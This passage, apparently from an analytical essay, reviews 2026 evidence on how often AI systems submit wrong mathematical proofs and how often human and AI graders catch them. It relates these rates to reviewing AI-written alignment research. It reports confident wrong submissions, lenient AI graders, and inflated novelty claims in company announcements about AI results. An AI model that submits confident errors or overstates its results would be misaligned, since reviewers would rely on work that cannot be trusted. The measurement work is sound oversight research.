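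### The first round with referees

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a second round in which the researchers ran every system themselves. They chose ten problems in fields from computability theory to geometry, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. In April, the problems' authors had tried them on models including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a 30-minute limit, and none had solved any of the ten.

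The four systems that took part were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three *harnesses*, which are programs that call one or more models many times to break a problem into steps and check the work. Each system had 24 hours, no human help and one chance to submit. The organisers asked for ten write-ups and gave no credit for leaving a problem blank.

About 30 specialists graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them, and at least two specialists read each one. They rated each solution as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. Revisions counted as minor if the specialists would trust a competent mathematician to fix the error without anyone checking the correction. The first two ratings counted as a pass, so a passing proof could still contain small errors. According to Nature, this was the first test to combine research-level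 questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

The systems produced 39 solutions, one fewer than planned because of a technical fault. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution passed. For two more, the best solution needed major revisions. No system made substantial progress on the remaining problem, which was about maps between four-dimensional rectangles. One system solved a problem about random differential equations with a new approach that impressed the referees.

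Seven out of ten overstates how reliable the systems were, because a problem counted as solved if any of the four got it right. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best single system got six or seven basically right. First Proof's later comparison implies that ProofCouncil scored seven and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro scored five, so a mathematician who took ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answers to these problems at face value would have been wrong about half the time. ProofCouncil is a harness from the team behind IMProofBench, another benchmark on which models write full research-level proofs and people grade parts of them.

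### When a wrong answer costs more than none

In the third round, the organisers changed the incentives by having referees score correctness on a scale from −1 to 1. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI for formal mathematics, wrong solutions could get negative scores, while a blank page or an openly partial result scored zero.

Suppose a correct proof earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and a blank page earns 0. If a proof has probability p of being right, submitting it earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, which is positive only if p is above one half. A proof with a 30% chance of being right earns −0.4 on average, so the system should leave the page blank. To score well, a system must therefore estimate how likely its proofs are to be right, as well as write them.

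The organisers ran the tests between 2 and 5 October, and First Proof (2026) published the results on 14 October. GPT-6 Astra, the newest flagship model, took part alone and as a base model for two academic harnesses, ProofCouncil and MerLean. Anthropic provided Siege, a harness that uses Claude Opus 5.5. The fifth system, Humanize, uses Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. The table uses the scores in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), where a score of at least 0.5 counts as correct. Only Siege left problems blank, according to the chart in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026).

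| System | Submitted | Correct | Not correct | Share of submissions not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 10 | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 7 | 3 | 30% |
| Siege | 5 | 3 | 2 | 40% |
| MerLean | 10 | 4 | 6 | 60% |
| Humanize | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100% |

A submission can fail to be correct without being a confident error, if the system admitted that its result was partial. Even so, the last column is about as direct an estimate of e as anyone has for AI research proofs.

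Siege's results bear on whether AI systems will flag their own bad work. It submitted proofs for only five of the ten problems, and two of the five were wrong. GPT-6 Astra submitted proofs for all ten and sent the referees more wrong ones, but a smaller share of its proofs were wrong. The scores don't show how good Siege's judgement was, because nobody graded the proofs it might have submitted for the other five problems. If all five would have been wrong, it caught five of its seven errors, but if all five would have been right, it withheld five correct proofs and submitted two wrong ones. All five problems were solvable, since at least one system solved each of the ten.

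Humanize had the same incentive and submitted ten solutions, all with major errors. The penalty alone therefore didn't make a weak system cautious.

The three systems that used GPT-6 Astra scored nine, seven and four, so e depends heavily on the software around a model. ProofCouncil did better than Astra alone, but it also called several other models, including the more powerful Astra Pro, and its run cost $1,888, compared with $36 for Astra alone. Part of that money paid for checking, so its 10% partly reflects how well the system caught its own errors. This is mildly encouraging for alignment research, where AI systems could also check each other's work before people see it. But ProofCouncil beat Astra alone by only two problems, and proofs are unusually easy to check.

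### Easier theorems and competition problems

The error rate is far lower on well-known theorems. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, an ancient text on geometry and number theory, citing only definitions, basic assumptions and earlier propositions. An AI judge looked for faulty proofs, and two human experts reviewed every proof it marked as wrong and a sample of those it marked as correct but unlike Euclid's. Claude Opus 4.6 made 9, 7 and 10 errors in three runs, a rate of about 2%. The judge found no errors by two newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, but no human experts checked those results.

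The true rates could be higher, because the experts didn't read most of the proofs that the judge had passed. The errors also tended to recur on the same propositions. Opus 4.6 got four propositions wrong in two of its three runs, and none wrong in all three. If each run's errors had fallen on random propositions, we would expect only about 0.5 propositions to fail twice. Errors were more common on propositions with long proofs. In English translation, Euclid's proofs averaged 755 words for the propositions that Opus got wrong, against 153 for those where it cited exactly the same earlier results as Euclid.

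Competition problems fall somewhere in between. In July 2025 an OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, with 35 points out of 42. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system based on Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open models, that officially entered the 2026 contest and scored 30 points, one above the gold cutoff. The system ran each proof through its own panel of AI checks before submitting it. All six submitted proofs passed these checks, and official graders gave four of them the full seven points. The other two earned two points between them, so a third of the proofs the system had approved were mostly wrong.

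### Wrong answers and missing answers

Some tests require a final answer instead of a proof. They don't check the reasoning, but they can cover many more attempts and make it easy to separate wrong answers from missing ones.

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Balakin, Bóna and colleagues, 2026) collects 100 research-level questions, with known answers, from 49 mathematicians. In May, three models attempted each question 20 times. They often gave no answer, so the error rates here cover only the runs that produced one. GPT-5.5 answered in 1,389 of its 2,000 runs, and 346 of those answers (25%) were wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro was wrong in 426 of 832 answers (51%), and Claude Opus 4.7 in 1,012 of 1,306 (77%).

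GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 answered about equally often, in 69% and 65% of runs, but Opus's answers were wrong three times as often. If Opus had been able to tell which questions it couldn't solve, it would have answered much less often. Gemini came closer to this, answering in only 42% of runs, but half of those answers were still wrong. A missing answer doesn't necessarily mean that the model knew it couldn't solve the question, since runs on these questions often ended in a timeout or an error.

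These figures are already out of date. In September, GPT-6 Astra answered 91 of the 100 questions correctly in a single run with web search and code execution, so at most 9% of its answers were wrong by the contributors' answer key.

The answer key was sometimes wrong, however. During the later evaluations, contributors corrected four answers, three of them to the answer that GPT-5.5 Pro had given. Before the corrections, those three would have counted as its errors. Balakin and colleagues also mention that the research organisation Epoch AI found errors in 42% of FrontierMath, a well-known set of 350 difficult problems. Even in mathematics, establishing the correct answers can take several rounds of correction, and the AI systems being tested may help find the mistakes.

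### From scores to an error rate

Ten problems are too few to estimate an error rate precisely. If First Proof's third-round problems were a random sample of similar problems, GPT-6 Astra's three failures in ten would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true error rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. For ProofCouncil's single failure, the range is from below 1% to about 45%. *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the second and third rounds to get a larger sample, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

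The problems also weren't a random sample of what mathematicians do. In the second round, the organisers kept only problems that several good models had failed to solve in half an hour, which raises the measured error rate relative to everyday work. But every problem had a known solution of no more than a few pages, which lowers the error rate. A researcher who gives a model an open question can't be sure that a short proof exists, or even that the statement is true. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tries to avoid this kind of selection by testing models on randomly sampled conjectures from human mathematicians.

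The estimates are nevertheless useful for the best-case argument. On hard research problems in October 2026, a leading model working alone still submitted three unsuccessful proofs out of ten, even though it would have scored better by leaving a wrong one blank. So the favourable conditions of mathematics haven't yet eliminated confident error, though it is less common than in the first round, when public models produced proofs for ten problems and only two held up. Anyone who uses the argument to predict how reliable alignment research will be in a year should expect the error rate in mathematics to have changed again by then.

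None of these scores measure whether AI systems can find interesting conjectures and the right definitions. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues consider this work at least as important as proving theorems, but they have no concrete proposal for testing it. First Proof's problems come with the definitions already chosen and the question already precise, whereas the agent in the imaginary honesty study had to make such choices itself.

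## Tests of how well people and models catch wrong proofs

First Proof's organisers could count GPT-6 Astra's three unsuccessful proofs because referees had found problems in them. How much wrong work gets past review depends on both the error rate and the catch rate, d. To measure d, researchers take proofs that experts have already marked, hide the marks and ask another grader to judge them. This grader is usually an AI model, partly because models now write more proofs than people can check.

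### False acceptance and false rejection

A *false acceptance* is a flawed proof that the grader passes, and a *false rejection* is a valid proof that the grader fails. The *catch rate* is the share of flawed proofs that the grader fails, so a grader who passes 40 of 100 flawed proofs has a catch rate of 0.6, regardless of how many valid proofs the grader fails.

A single figure for agreement with experts combines how often a grader passes valid proofs with how often it catches wrong ones. Suppose 90 of 100 proofs are valid. A grader who passes all of them without reading agrees with the experts 90% of the time and catches no errors. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) describes a set of 435 AI-written proofs, of which experts passed only 94. A grader who failed every proof in that set would agree with the experts 78.4% of the time.

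*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared AI graders with experts on university-level mathematics. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs for 272 problems from sources such as textbooks and qualifying exams. Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours marking the proofs on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.9 as the pass mark. Seven models then marked the same proofs.

The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, so 1,000 proofs would include 677 valid and 323 flawed ones. The table converts the published rates for three of the AI graders into counts for those 1,000 proofs.

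| AI grader | Flawed proofs accepted | Catch rate | Valid proofs rejected | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 242 | 25% | 17 | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 128 | 60% | 83 | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 123 | 62% | 59 | 82% |

Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta, agreed with the experts on about three proofs in four but missed three quarters of the flawed ones. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of all the proofs, and the experts passed 67.7%. These rates are close only because the sound proofs DeepSeek-V3 rejected partly offset the flawed ones it accepted. GPT-5.2 Pro was the best of the seven models by most measures, but about one in six of the proofs it passed was flawed.

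When the AI graders erred, they were usually too lenient. They were most lenient in combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct a new object. But in complex analysis, several were harsher than the experts, who accepted proofs that left out standard steps. Two of the seven graders also gave slightly higher marks to proofs with denser mathematical notation.

Some of these false acceptances are minor, because a nearly correct proof with one small, isolated mistake got 0.75 from the experts and so counted as flawed. The AI graders also had to give a mark before explaining it, which may have made them less accurate. But when Gonzalez and colleagues let the models write out their criticisms, the models often described a substantial flaw and still accepted the proof.

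### How much depends on the instructions

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested two leading models and four smaller open ones on olympiad-level proofs that people had graded. Its main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of valid proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. A grader who accepts every proof scores 50%, however many of the proofs are valid.

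Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 87.7%, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-35B did worst, with 76.6%. Most of the gap between the large and small models came from accepting flawed proofs, which the small models did more often by 13.3 percentage points on average. The two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. The small models were also less consistent when they judged the same proof three times.

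Naik and colleagues read through the false acceptances and found two common patterns. Sometimes the grader repeated the flawed argument and agreed with it. Other times it filled in a missing step itself and gave the proof credit for that step, as a generous human reader might.

A prompt that demanded a strict step-by-step check brought false acceptances close to zero for most models, largely because it made them reject more correct proofs as well as more wrong ones. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3%. A grader who rejects every proof has a catch rate of 100%, so a catch rate means little without the false rejection rate.

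Varying the instructions worked better. With an AI agent's help, the researchers searched for prompts that would help one of the smaller models find the errors in 140 flawed proofs. The model found the right error in 108 of them with the strictest single prompt, and in 137 with twelve different prompts combined. The second figure is optimistic because the agent had refined the prompts on those same proofs, and some of the prompts also led the model to reject over a third of the valid ones. A later version accepted a proof if at least eight of twelve votes were in favour. On one set of proofs, it raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%. So the small models had missed many errors they could recognise.

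Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, dealt with the trade-off by allowing their graders to reject at most 5% of the valid proofs, then measuring how many flawed ones they caught. They used weak models as graders to imitate a reviewer facing work that is too hard for it. On research-level proofs, a model that voted repeatedly on each whole proof caught 36% of the flawed ones. When the model first listed possible errors and then judged each separately, it caught 58%.

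The second method works because judging a named error is easier than finding one. When the model judged whole proofs, it ranked a random flawed proof as more suspect than a random valid one about 68% of the time. When it judged specific alleged errors, the equivalent figure for telling real, serious errors from the rest was 90%. This is some evidence for the view of Carlsmith's critic that it is harder to check that a paper has no flaws than that it has a particular one. It also suggests that AI systems could help raise d in alignment research by pointing out possible flaws, since a reviewer may be able to judge a flaw they would never have found.

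### Checking a proof in pieces

A complete translation into Lean would settle whether a proof is valid, but for current research it can take months or years. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, propose a less formal alternative. *Pseudo-formalisation* means rewriting a proof in ordinary language as small modules, each stating its premises, its conclusion and the argument connecting them. A model rewrites the proof and checks each module separately, assuming that any results the module uses from other modules are correct. It then decides which of its objections are serious.

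One of their examples comes from an olympiad problem. The solution first shows that a set S can't contain both a number d and its negative, −d. A later lemma uses this as if it meant that all the non-zero numbers in S have the same sign. That doesn't follow, since the set {1, −2} meets the first condition but has one positive and one negative member. A module puts the two statements side by side, whereas in a long proof they may be far apart, and a reader can easily remember the first as slightly stronger than it was.

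Barkallah and colleagues tested the method on research mathematics using solutions from First Proof's second round. They dropped one system whose proofs were full of errors. From the rest they kept only solutions that every referee had rated essentially flawless or that every referee had sent back for major revisions. This left 16 proofs, 3 correct and 13 flawed, in which the referees had identified 24 separate errors.

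GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors when it read the proofs as written and 66% when it checked the modules. In both cases, about three quarters of the errors it reported matched one that the referees had identified. Checking the modules repeatedly raised the share of errors it found to 71%.

These are percentages of errors caught, and a reviewer has to find only one serious error to reject a proof, so the catch rate for whole proofs could be higher. But the researchers had kept only cases on which the referees agreed, and the disputed ones were probably harder to judge. Three correct proofs are also too few to show how often the method would reject valid work.

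The same researchers tested a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, on two other collections. After eight runs, it had missed about 10% of the faulty steps in competition proofs and about 40% of the errors that authors had later acknowledged in 100 research papers. Breaking the papers into modules helped, but they remained much harder to check than the competition proofs.

### Proofs that come with code

The Ramanujan Challenge, a public contest in July and August 2026, asked people to prove formulas involving constants such as π and allowed them to use AI. The organisers received 228 entries, containing 4,802 pages of informal proofs and more than a million lines of supporting code. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) describe the pipeline they built to help mark the entries.

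The pipeline first runs the code and records the result. One AI agent then summarises the informal proof and lists its problems, another does the same for the code, and a third compares the two summaries. Finally, a model reads the entry and these notes, and rates the proof and the code separately as correct, partial or having major issues. The organisers tested three models with and without the notes, on roughly equal budgets, using 137 entries that people had also marked.

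The table gives the combined results. The catch rates are calculated from the published false acceptances and the number of entries that people marked as less than correct.

| Measure | Proofs, without notes | Proofs, with notes | Code, without notes | Code, with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptances, as a share of all verdicts | 7.1% | 4.9% | 23.6% | 11.7% |
| Catch rate | 88% | 92% | 70% | 85% |
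| Agreement with human verdicts | 66.2% | 63.3% | 54.2% | 63.3% |

For the informal proofs, the notes mainly made the models stricter. The share of correct proofs that they marked down rose from 28.4% to 35.8%. They gave about 9 fewer verdicts that accepted a wrong proof and about 12 more that marked down a correct one, so their overall agreement with people fell slightly. That could still be an improvement in a safety assessment, where accepting a wrong result may be far worse than rechecking a right one.

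For code, the notes reduced false acceptances without lowering agreement. But with or without the notes, the models accepted flawed code more readily than flawed proofs. Most of their mistakes involved code that people had rated as partial, for instance because it verified only part of the argument. Such a program can run without errors and still establish less than its author claims, much like the imaginary honesty study.

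The human verdicts may be wrong. Only one person marked each part of an entry, and the markers of the informal proofs had AI-generated summaries and an AI assistant. If a marker and the models missed the same error, the proof was recorded as correct and the error was left out of the calculation.

### How far human referees agree

All these studies treat the experts' verdicts as ground truth, so it matters how often experts agree. In *IMProofBench* (2025), several people independently graded AI answers to 43 research-level questions, giving 144 pairs of judgements. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the solution contained incorrect logic. That second rate is not high, because two graders who each chose yes or no at random with equal probability would agree 50% of the time. The benchmark's regular graders know their own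 questions better and would probably agree more often.

Some researchers settle disagreements between graders in ways that make the final marks look more certain than the original ones. In the university-level study by Gonzalez and colleagues, two experts marked each proof where possible, and a third decided when they disagreed. The graders in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) discussed any marks that differed by more than one point on a seven-point scale, and they could consult an AI's judgement before giving their own. These are sensible ways to produce an answer key, but they make it harder to tell how reliable a single reviewer would have been.

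First Proof's referees had limited time. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, they graded the second round's solutions mainly at a two-day meeting, and each referee had about three solutions to read, each up to 12 pages long. Barkallah and colleagues later filtered the solutions from the three systems they kept for referee agreement, which removed nearly half of them. The share on which referees disagreed may be lower, because the filter also removed any solutions on which they agreed on a different verdict, such as minor revisions.

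Experts can also disagree because a proof relies on a convention it doesn't state. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), an AI checker accepted 8 of 11 valid proofs and got stuck on the other three for this reason. One of them needed certain numbers to be greater than zero, which specialists assume, but the problem's definition also allowed zero. A careful outsider might therefore not accept a proof that a specialist would pass.

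### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Two reviewers can agree perfectly and still both miss errors. If they work independently, the overlap between their lists of errors gives an estimate of how many they both missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some, releasing them and seeing what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors in a collection of proofs, another finds 10, and 6 errors are on both lists. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests that she catches about half of all errors. Since she found 10 altogether, there should be about 20. In general, the estimate is the first reviewer's total times the second's, divided by the number they share:

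12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the two reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so about 4 of the estimated 20 remain. This method doesn't require an answer key, but someone has to confirm that the reported errors are real and decide when two reports describe the same one. The estimate is also rough with numbers this small. If the reviewers had found 5 errors in common instead of 6, the estimated total would have been 24.

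The calculation assumes that the second reviewer is equally likely to find errors the first one missed and errors the first one found. Suppose the proofs contain another 10 errors that neither reviewer can see, perhaps because both learned the same false "standard fact". Their lists and the estimate of 20 stay the same, but there are now 30 errors, and 14 remain unfound instead of 4.

The estimate can be too low even if both reviewers are able to see every error. If there are 20 easy errors that each reviewer catches 80% of the time and 20 hard ones that each catches 20% of the time, each reviewer finds 20 errors on average and they share 13.6, mostly easy ones. The formula gives 20 × 20 / 13.6, or about 29, when the true number is 40. The estimate can also be too high if the reviewers specialise. If one checks the calculations and the other checks the citations, they will share few errors.

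Models trained in similar ways are likely to share blind spots, and repeated runs of one model clearly do. When GPT-5.5 read the First Proof solutions as written, it found 54% of the errors in one run. Barkallah and colleagues found that extra runs added almost nothing, although three runs would have found about 90% of the errors (1 − 0.46³) if each run missed errors independently. Nie and colleagues also found that extra votes from one model eventually stopped improving the catch rate.

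The evidence on different models is less direct. Gonzalez and colleagues found that AI graders hardly favoured proofs by models from the same company. This is mildly reassuring, but the result concerns average marks, and two models can be equally strict on average while missing the same errors. Graders from several companies were too lenient in combinatorics, which suggests that models from different companies share at least some weaknesses.

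The same problem arises when one model proposes a result and another checks it. In *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an economist who used this arrangement warns that a flawed lemma would go undetected if both models accepted it. Making the reviewers different, as the twelve varied prompts did, helps. A company could also have a person and a model review the same alignment studies separately, then apply the formula to their lists. If both tend to overlook the same subtle flaws, the company should treat the formula's estimate as a minimum.

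### Catch rates without an answer key

The catch rates in these studies are probably an upper bound on the same reviewers' rates where no answer key exists, because a key contains only errors that someone has already found. If a reviewer catches 16 of the 20 errors in the key, the measured rate is 80%. But if the proofs contain 10 more errors that neither the reviewer nor the experts noticed, the true rate is 16 out of 30, or 53%.

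Researchers also use the answer key to set up the review. Nie and colleagues could hold false rejections to 5% because they knew which proofs were valid, and Naik and colleagues could choose effective prompts because they knew which proofs were flawed. Reviewers of an honesty study have no answer key to show whether they are too strict or too lenient.

The bound applies to a given reviewer, and better reviewers keep becoming available. Most of the models in these tests are older than GPT-6 Astra, and a newer model might catch more errors in an alignment study than GPT-5.2 Pro caught in university-level proofs.

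Some alignment research may be easier to review than mathematics. Only someone who knew the field could spot the false step in the answer to Hairer's question, but a reader with no special training could ask whether the honesty study ever gave the model a reason to lie. Many flaws in experiments are familiar, such as a missing control group or test questions that were in the training data, so reviewers can use a checklist. They can also rerun the experiment with new questions.

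The results for code in the Ramanujan Challenge are some evidence against this, since the models accepted code that proved too little more often than flawed proofs. A reviewer who notices a flaw in an experiment also has to decide how much it matters. If the honesty study's questions were too easy, for example, its result is still some evidence, and reviewers who all see the problem may disagree about whether to rely on the study.

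## The record of published AI mathematics

The graders in these tests read a fixed set of proofs for which the researchers already had expert verdicts. Published results are reviewed less systematically. Mathematicians read whatever interests them, as closely as they have time for, and nobody knows beforehand which proofs are wrong. People who rely on AI-written alignment research will be in much the same position. In 2026 OpenAI released two large batches of AI-written mathematics for mathematicians to review in this way, with ten results in August and 722 manuscripts in October.

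### Ten results in August

On 1 August OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems in fields including high-dimensional geometry, group theory and cryptography. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of Astra, the company's next major model at the time, found the arguments. People wrote the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then translated each argument into Lean.

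Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, tried to establish how much of the ten proofs outside readers had checked by the end of August. They reviewed 18 assessments of individual chapters (one chapter per result), the Lean files and later research, but did not reconstruct the proofs themselves. They found no confirmed substantive error remaining in any of the main results.

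The auditors use "confirmed" only if someone has shown that a statement is false, that an inference is invalid or that a theorem's conditions don't hold, or has produced a reproducible counterexample. If a necessary step lacks a justification, they call it a gap, and if nobody has checked a step deeply enough to judge it, they call the verification incomplete. A reviewer of Chapter 1, for example, recalculated the central constant and got the same value, about 0.6044, but did not claim to have rederived all the estimates behind it.

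"Still standing" refers to Chapter 6, where a reviewer had reported an error and later withdrew the objection. The chapter concerns games in which two cooperating players answer a referee's questions. The players can't talk to each other but may share entangled quantum particles. If they play n rounds at once, their chance of winning every round should fall as n grows, and the question is how fast. The computer scientist Henry Yuen proved a polynomial rate in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* he recalls that proving an exponential rate remained one of his favourite open problems. For 100 rounds, a polynomial rate of 1/n gives 1%, while an exponential rate of 0.9ⁿ gives about 0.003%.

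One lemma in OpenAI's proof has a condition on the average chance that the players *lose* a further round, given that they have won certain others. The manuscript writes "lose" as the symbol for winning with a bar over it. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the condition appeared to be about winning, and the reviewer objected that the lemma had it the wrong way round. The objection made sense for the altered formula, but a look at the typeset page showed that it didn't apply to the original.

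This was a false rejection, and it was not caused by anyone misunderstanding quantum games. It was easy to settle because both sides could look at the same formula. If a tool dropped some instructions from the transcripts used in an honesty study, a reviewer could misjudge the study for the same reason, and might have no clean copy to check against.

Chapter 8 is the only one the auditors decline to call fully verified. It concerns Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which limits how large a convex shape can be if its centre of mass is the only grid point inside it. Two reviewers found no confirmed error, but one asked for major revisions because several analytic steps were too compressed to check independently. Sienicki and Sienicki treat this as neither a refutation nor an approval, which seems right. They also refuse to average the two recommendations, because a proof isn't half verified when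 only one of two readers can follow it.

Later theorems may be better evidence than the reviews. Chapter 7 is about the closest vector problem, which is finding the point of a regular grid nearest to a given point. OpenAI's result is that it is hard even to find a grid point whose distance is within a factor of n^(1/400) of the shortest. A later preprint by Song raises that factor to almost n^(1/8). If it is hard to get within the larger factor, it is also hard to get within the smaller one. So if Song's proof is right and uses the same definitions and assumptions, OpenAI's conclusion is true even if OpenAI's proof has an error.

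Other follow-up work doesn't fully confirm the original results. Mathematicians have reused the construction in Chapter 3, which requires engaging closely with how it works, but they did not verify the chapter line by line. For Chapter 4, Zhou, with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found a separate counterexample to the conjecture that OpenAI had refuted. This confirms that the conjecture is false, but not OpenAI's stronger claim to have an infinite family of counterexamples.

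The audit is less independent than its title suggests. The Sienickis organised the review project, contributed to some of the assessments they summarise, including the one on Chapter 6, and used generative AI to help organise, write and check their article. They disclose all of this. They also warn that the 18 documents should not be counted as 18 independent reviewers, and Chapters 4, 6 and 9 each had only one assessment. The project accepts AI-led analyses if a person checks them and takes responsibility, so AI may have done part of this human audit of AI's work.

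Even if a perfect audit found all ten results correct, it would provide little evidence about e. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems the model had tried without reaching a solution. The sample is also small. A process that got 26% of such results wrong would still produce ten correct ones in a row about one time in twenty, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05.

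### Sound proofs with wrong claims attached

The clearest mistake in the August release was outside the proofs. OpenAI said in its announcement that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Scientific American reported that specialists who read the work in detail over the following days found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from the recent literature without properly citing them. Lean could not have caught this because it does not track where ideas come from.

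Something similar had happened in October 2025, when Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, part of a large collection of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the solutions were already in the literature. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, which its users announced as new discoveries. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" there meant only that he personally didn't know of a solution.

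Whether a result is new and how much it matters are fuzzy questions, even when the result is a theorem. In both cases the mathematics was correct but a claim about it was wrong. This gives some support to the pessimistic inference, because alignment research depends much more on claims of this kind, such as whether an experiment supports its summary. It is encouraging that people noticed the mistakes quickly, but they noticed because they already knew the relevant papers, and Bloom was about the best-placed person to correct a mistake about his own website.

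### 722 manuscripts in October

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem a month earlier. Infobae reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation, and that OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data rather than polished papers. The company warned that some of the unformalised results could contain errors.

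The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign. According to Retraction Watch, the error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on.

An invented example shows how one wrong sign can invalidate three papers. Suppose paper A describes a shape that has a special property only if a certain quantity is zero. The paper calculates 6 − 6 = 0, but the minus should have been a plus, so the quantity is 12 and the shape doesn't have the property. Papers B and C each start with "take the shape from paper A" and prove other things about it. Their own reasoning may be flawless, and a reviewer who checked only that reasoning would pass them both. They still prove nothing, because no shape with that property has been found.

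This is the most manageable form of the linked-error problem described in the discussion of safety assessments. A mathematician who uses an earlier construction normally cites it, so anyone who finds the wrong sign can follow the citations to every result that needs repair. If several alignment studies assume, without stating it, that a model can't tell when someone is testing it, a researcher who finds that the assumption is false can't use citations to find the affected studies.

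Accounts differ on who found the error. Infobae, relaying Scientific American, credits outside experts. *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a report from the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg, relays OpenAI's statement that it discovered the problems in an internal audit. Both could be true, for instance if an outsider's comment prompted the audit. If OpenAI's reviewers found the sign error unaided, the company could catch such an error but had published before it finished checking. If they needed an outsider to point it out, its internal review may have been less likely to catch this kind of error.

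It is also unclear from these accounts whether the withdrawn manuscripts had Lean proofs. They probably did not, at least for the step that failed, because Lean's kernel would have rejected it. If one of the three had an accepted Lean proof of its main result, that would be more worrying, because the statement in the Lean file must then have differed from the claim in the manuscript. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

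OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts at the same time. The changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer hypotheses and one update to an obsolete citation. Some of these are trivial and others may not be. According to The Conversation, as cited by Infobae, some of the corrected papers had contained flaws that invalidated their conclusions. Dan Roberts, a research lead at OpenAI, said that the company would keep adding formalisations and any corrections it found. Infobae still reported three withdrawals at the end of November, but it may have missed later changes to the repository.

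### Why three in 722 is not an error rate

After one day, three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4%) had been withdrawn. This figure counts only manuscripts in which somebody had already found an error that could not be quickly repaired, so it is not an estimate of the error rate. An error rate of 0.4% would be extraordinarily low for research mathematics by anyone.

By then, people must have carefully read far fewer than 722 of the manuscripts. If they had checked 300 closely and found these three, the error rate among the checked manuscripts would be 1%, or 10% if they had checked only 30. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in his area, number theory. According to Infobae, he thought only seven of them were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found it overwhelming just to go through the abstracts, which filled about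 40 pages.

In First Proof's second round, about 30 specialists spent two days grading 39 solutions, or about a day and a half of specialist time per solution. At that pace, checking 722 manuscripts would take roughly 1,100 specialist working days, and more if they are longer than the 12 pages First Proof allowed. The errors people find on the first day are likely to be the ones that are easy to spot, and Retraction Watch reports that Townsend expected more to turn up.

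The three withdrawals came from one mistake, so they can be counted as one error or as three wrong papers. The number of wrong papers matters to someone who picks a manuscript at random and relies on it, but counting the mistake three times would overstate how often the model slips. Adding the 14 revised manuscripts gives 17, or 2.4%, though that total mixes failed proofs with an out-of-date citation.

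Selection before release is a bigger difficulty. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. If each of the 372 families covers one problem, OpenAI published something on about 9% of the problems. The other 91% could include problems the model reported it couldn't solve, correct solutions OpenAI found uninteresting, and confident proofs OpenAI's reviewers found wrong. Only the last group would raise the model's error rate, so the best-case argument requires knowing its size.

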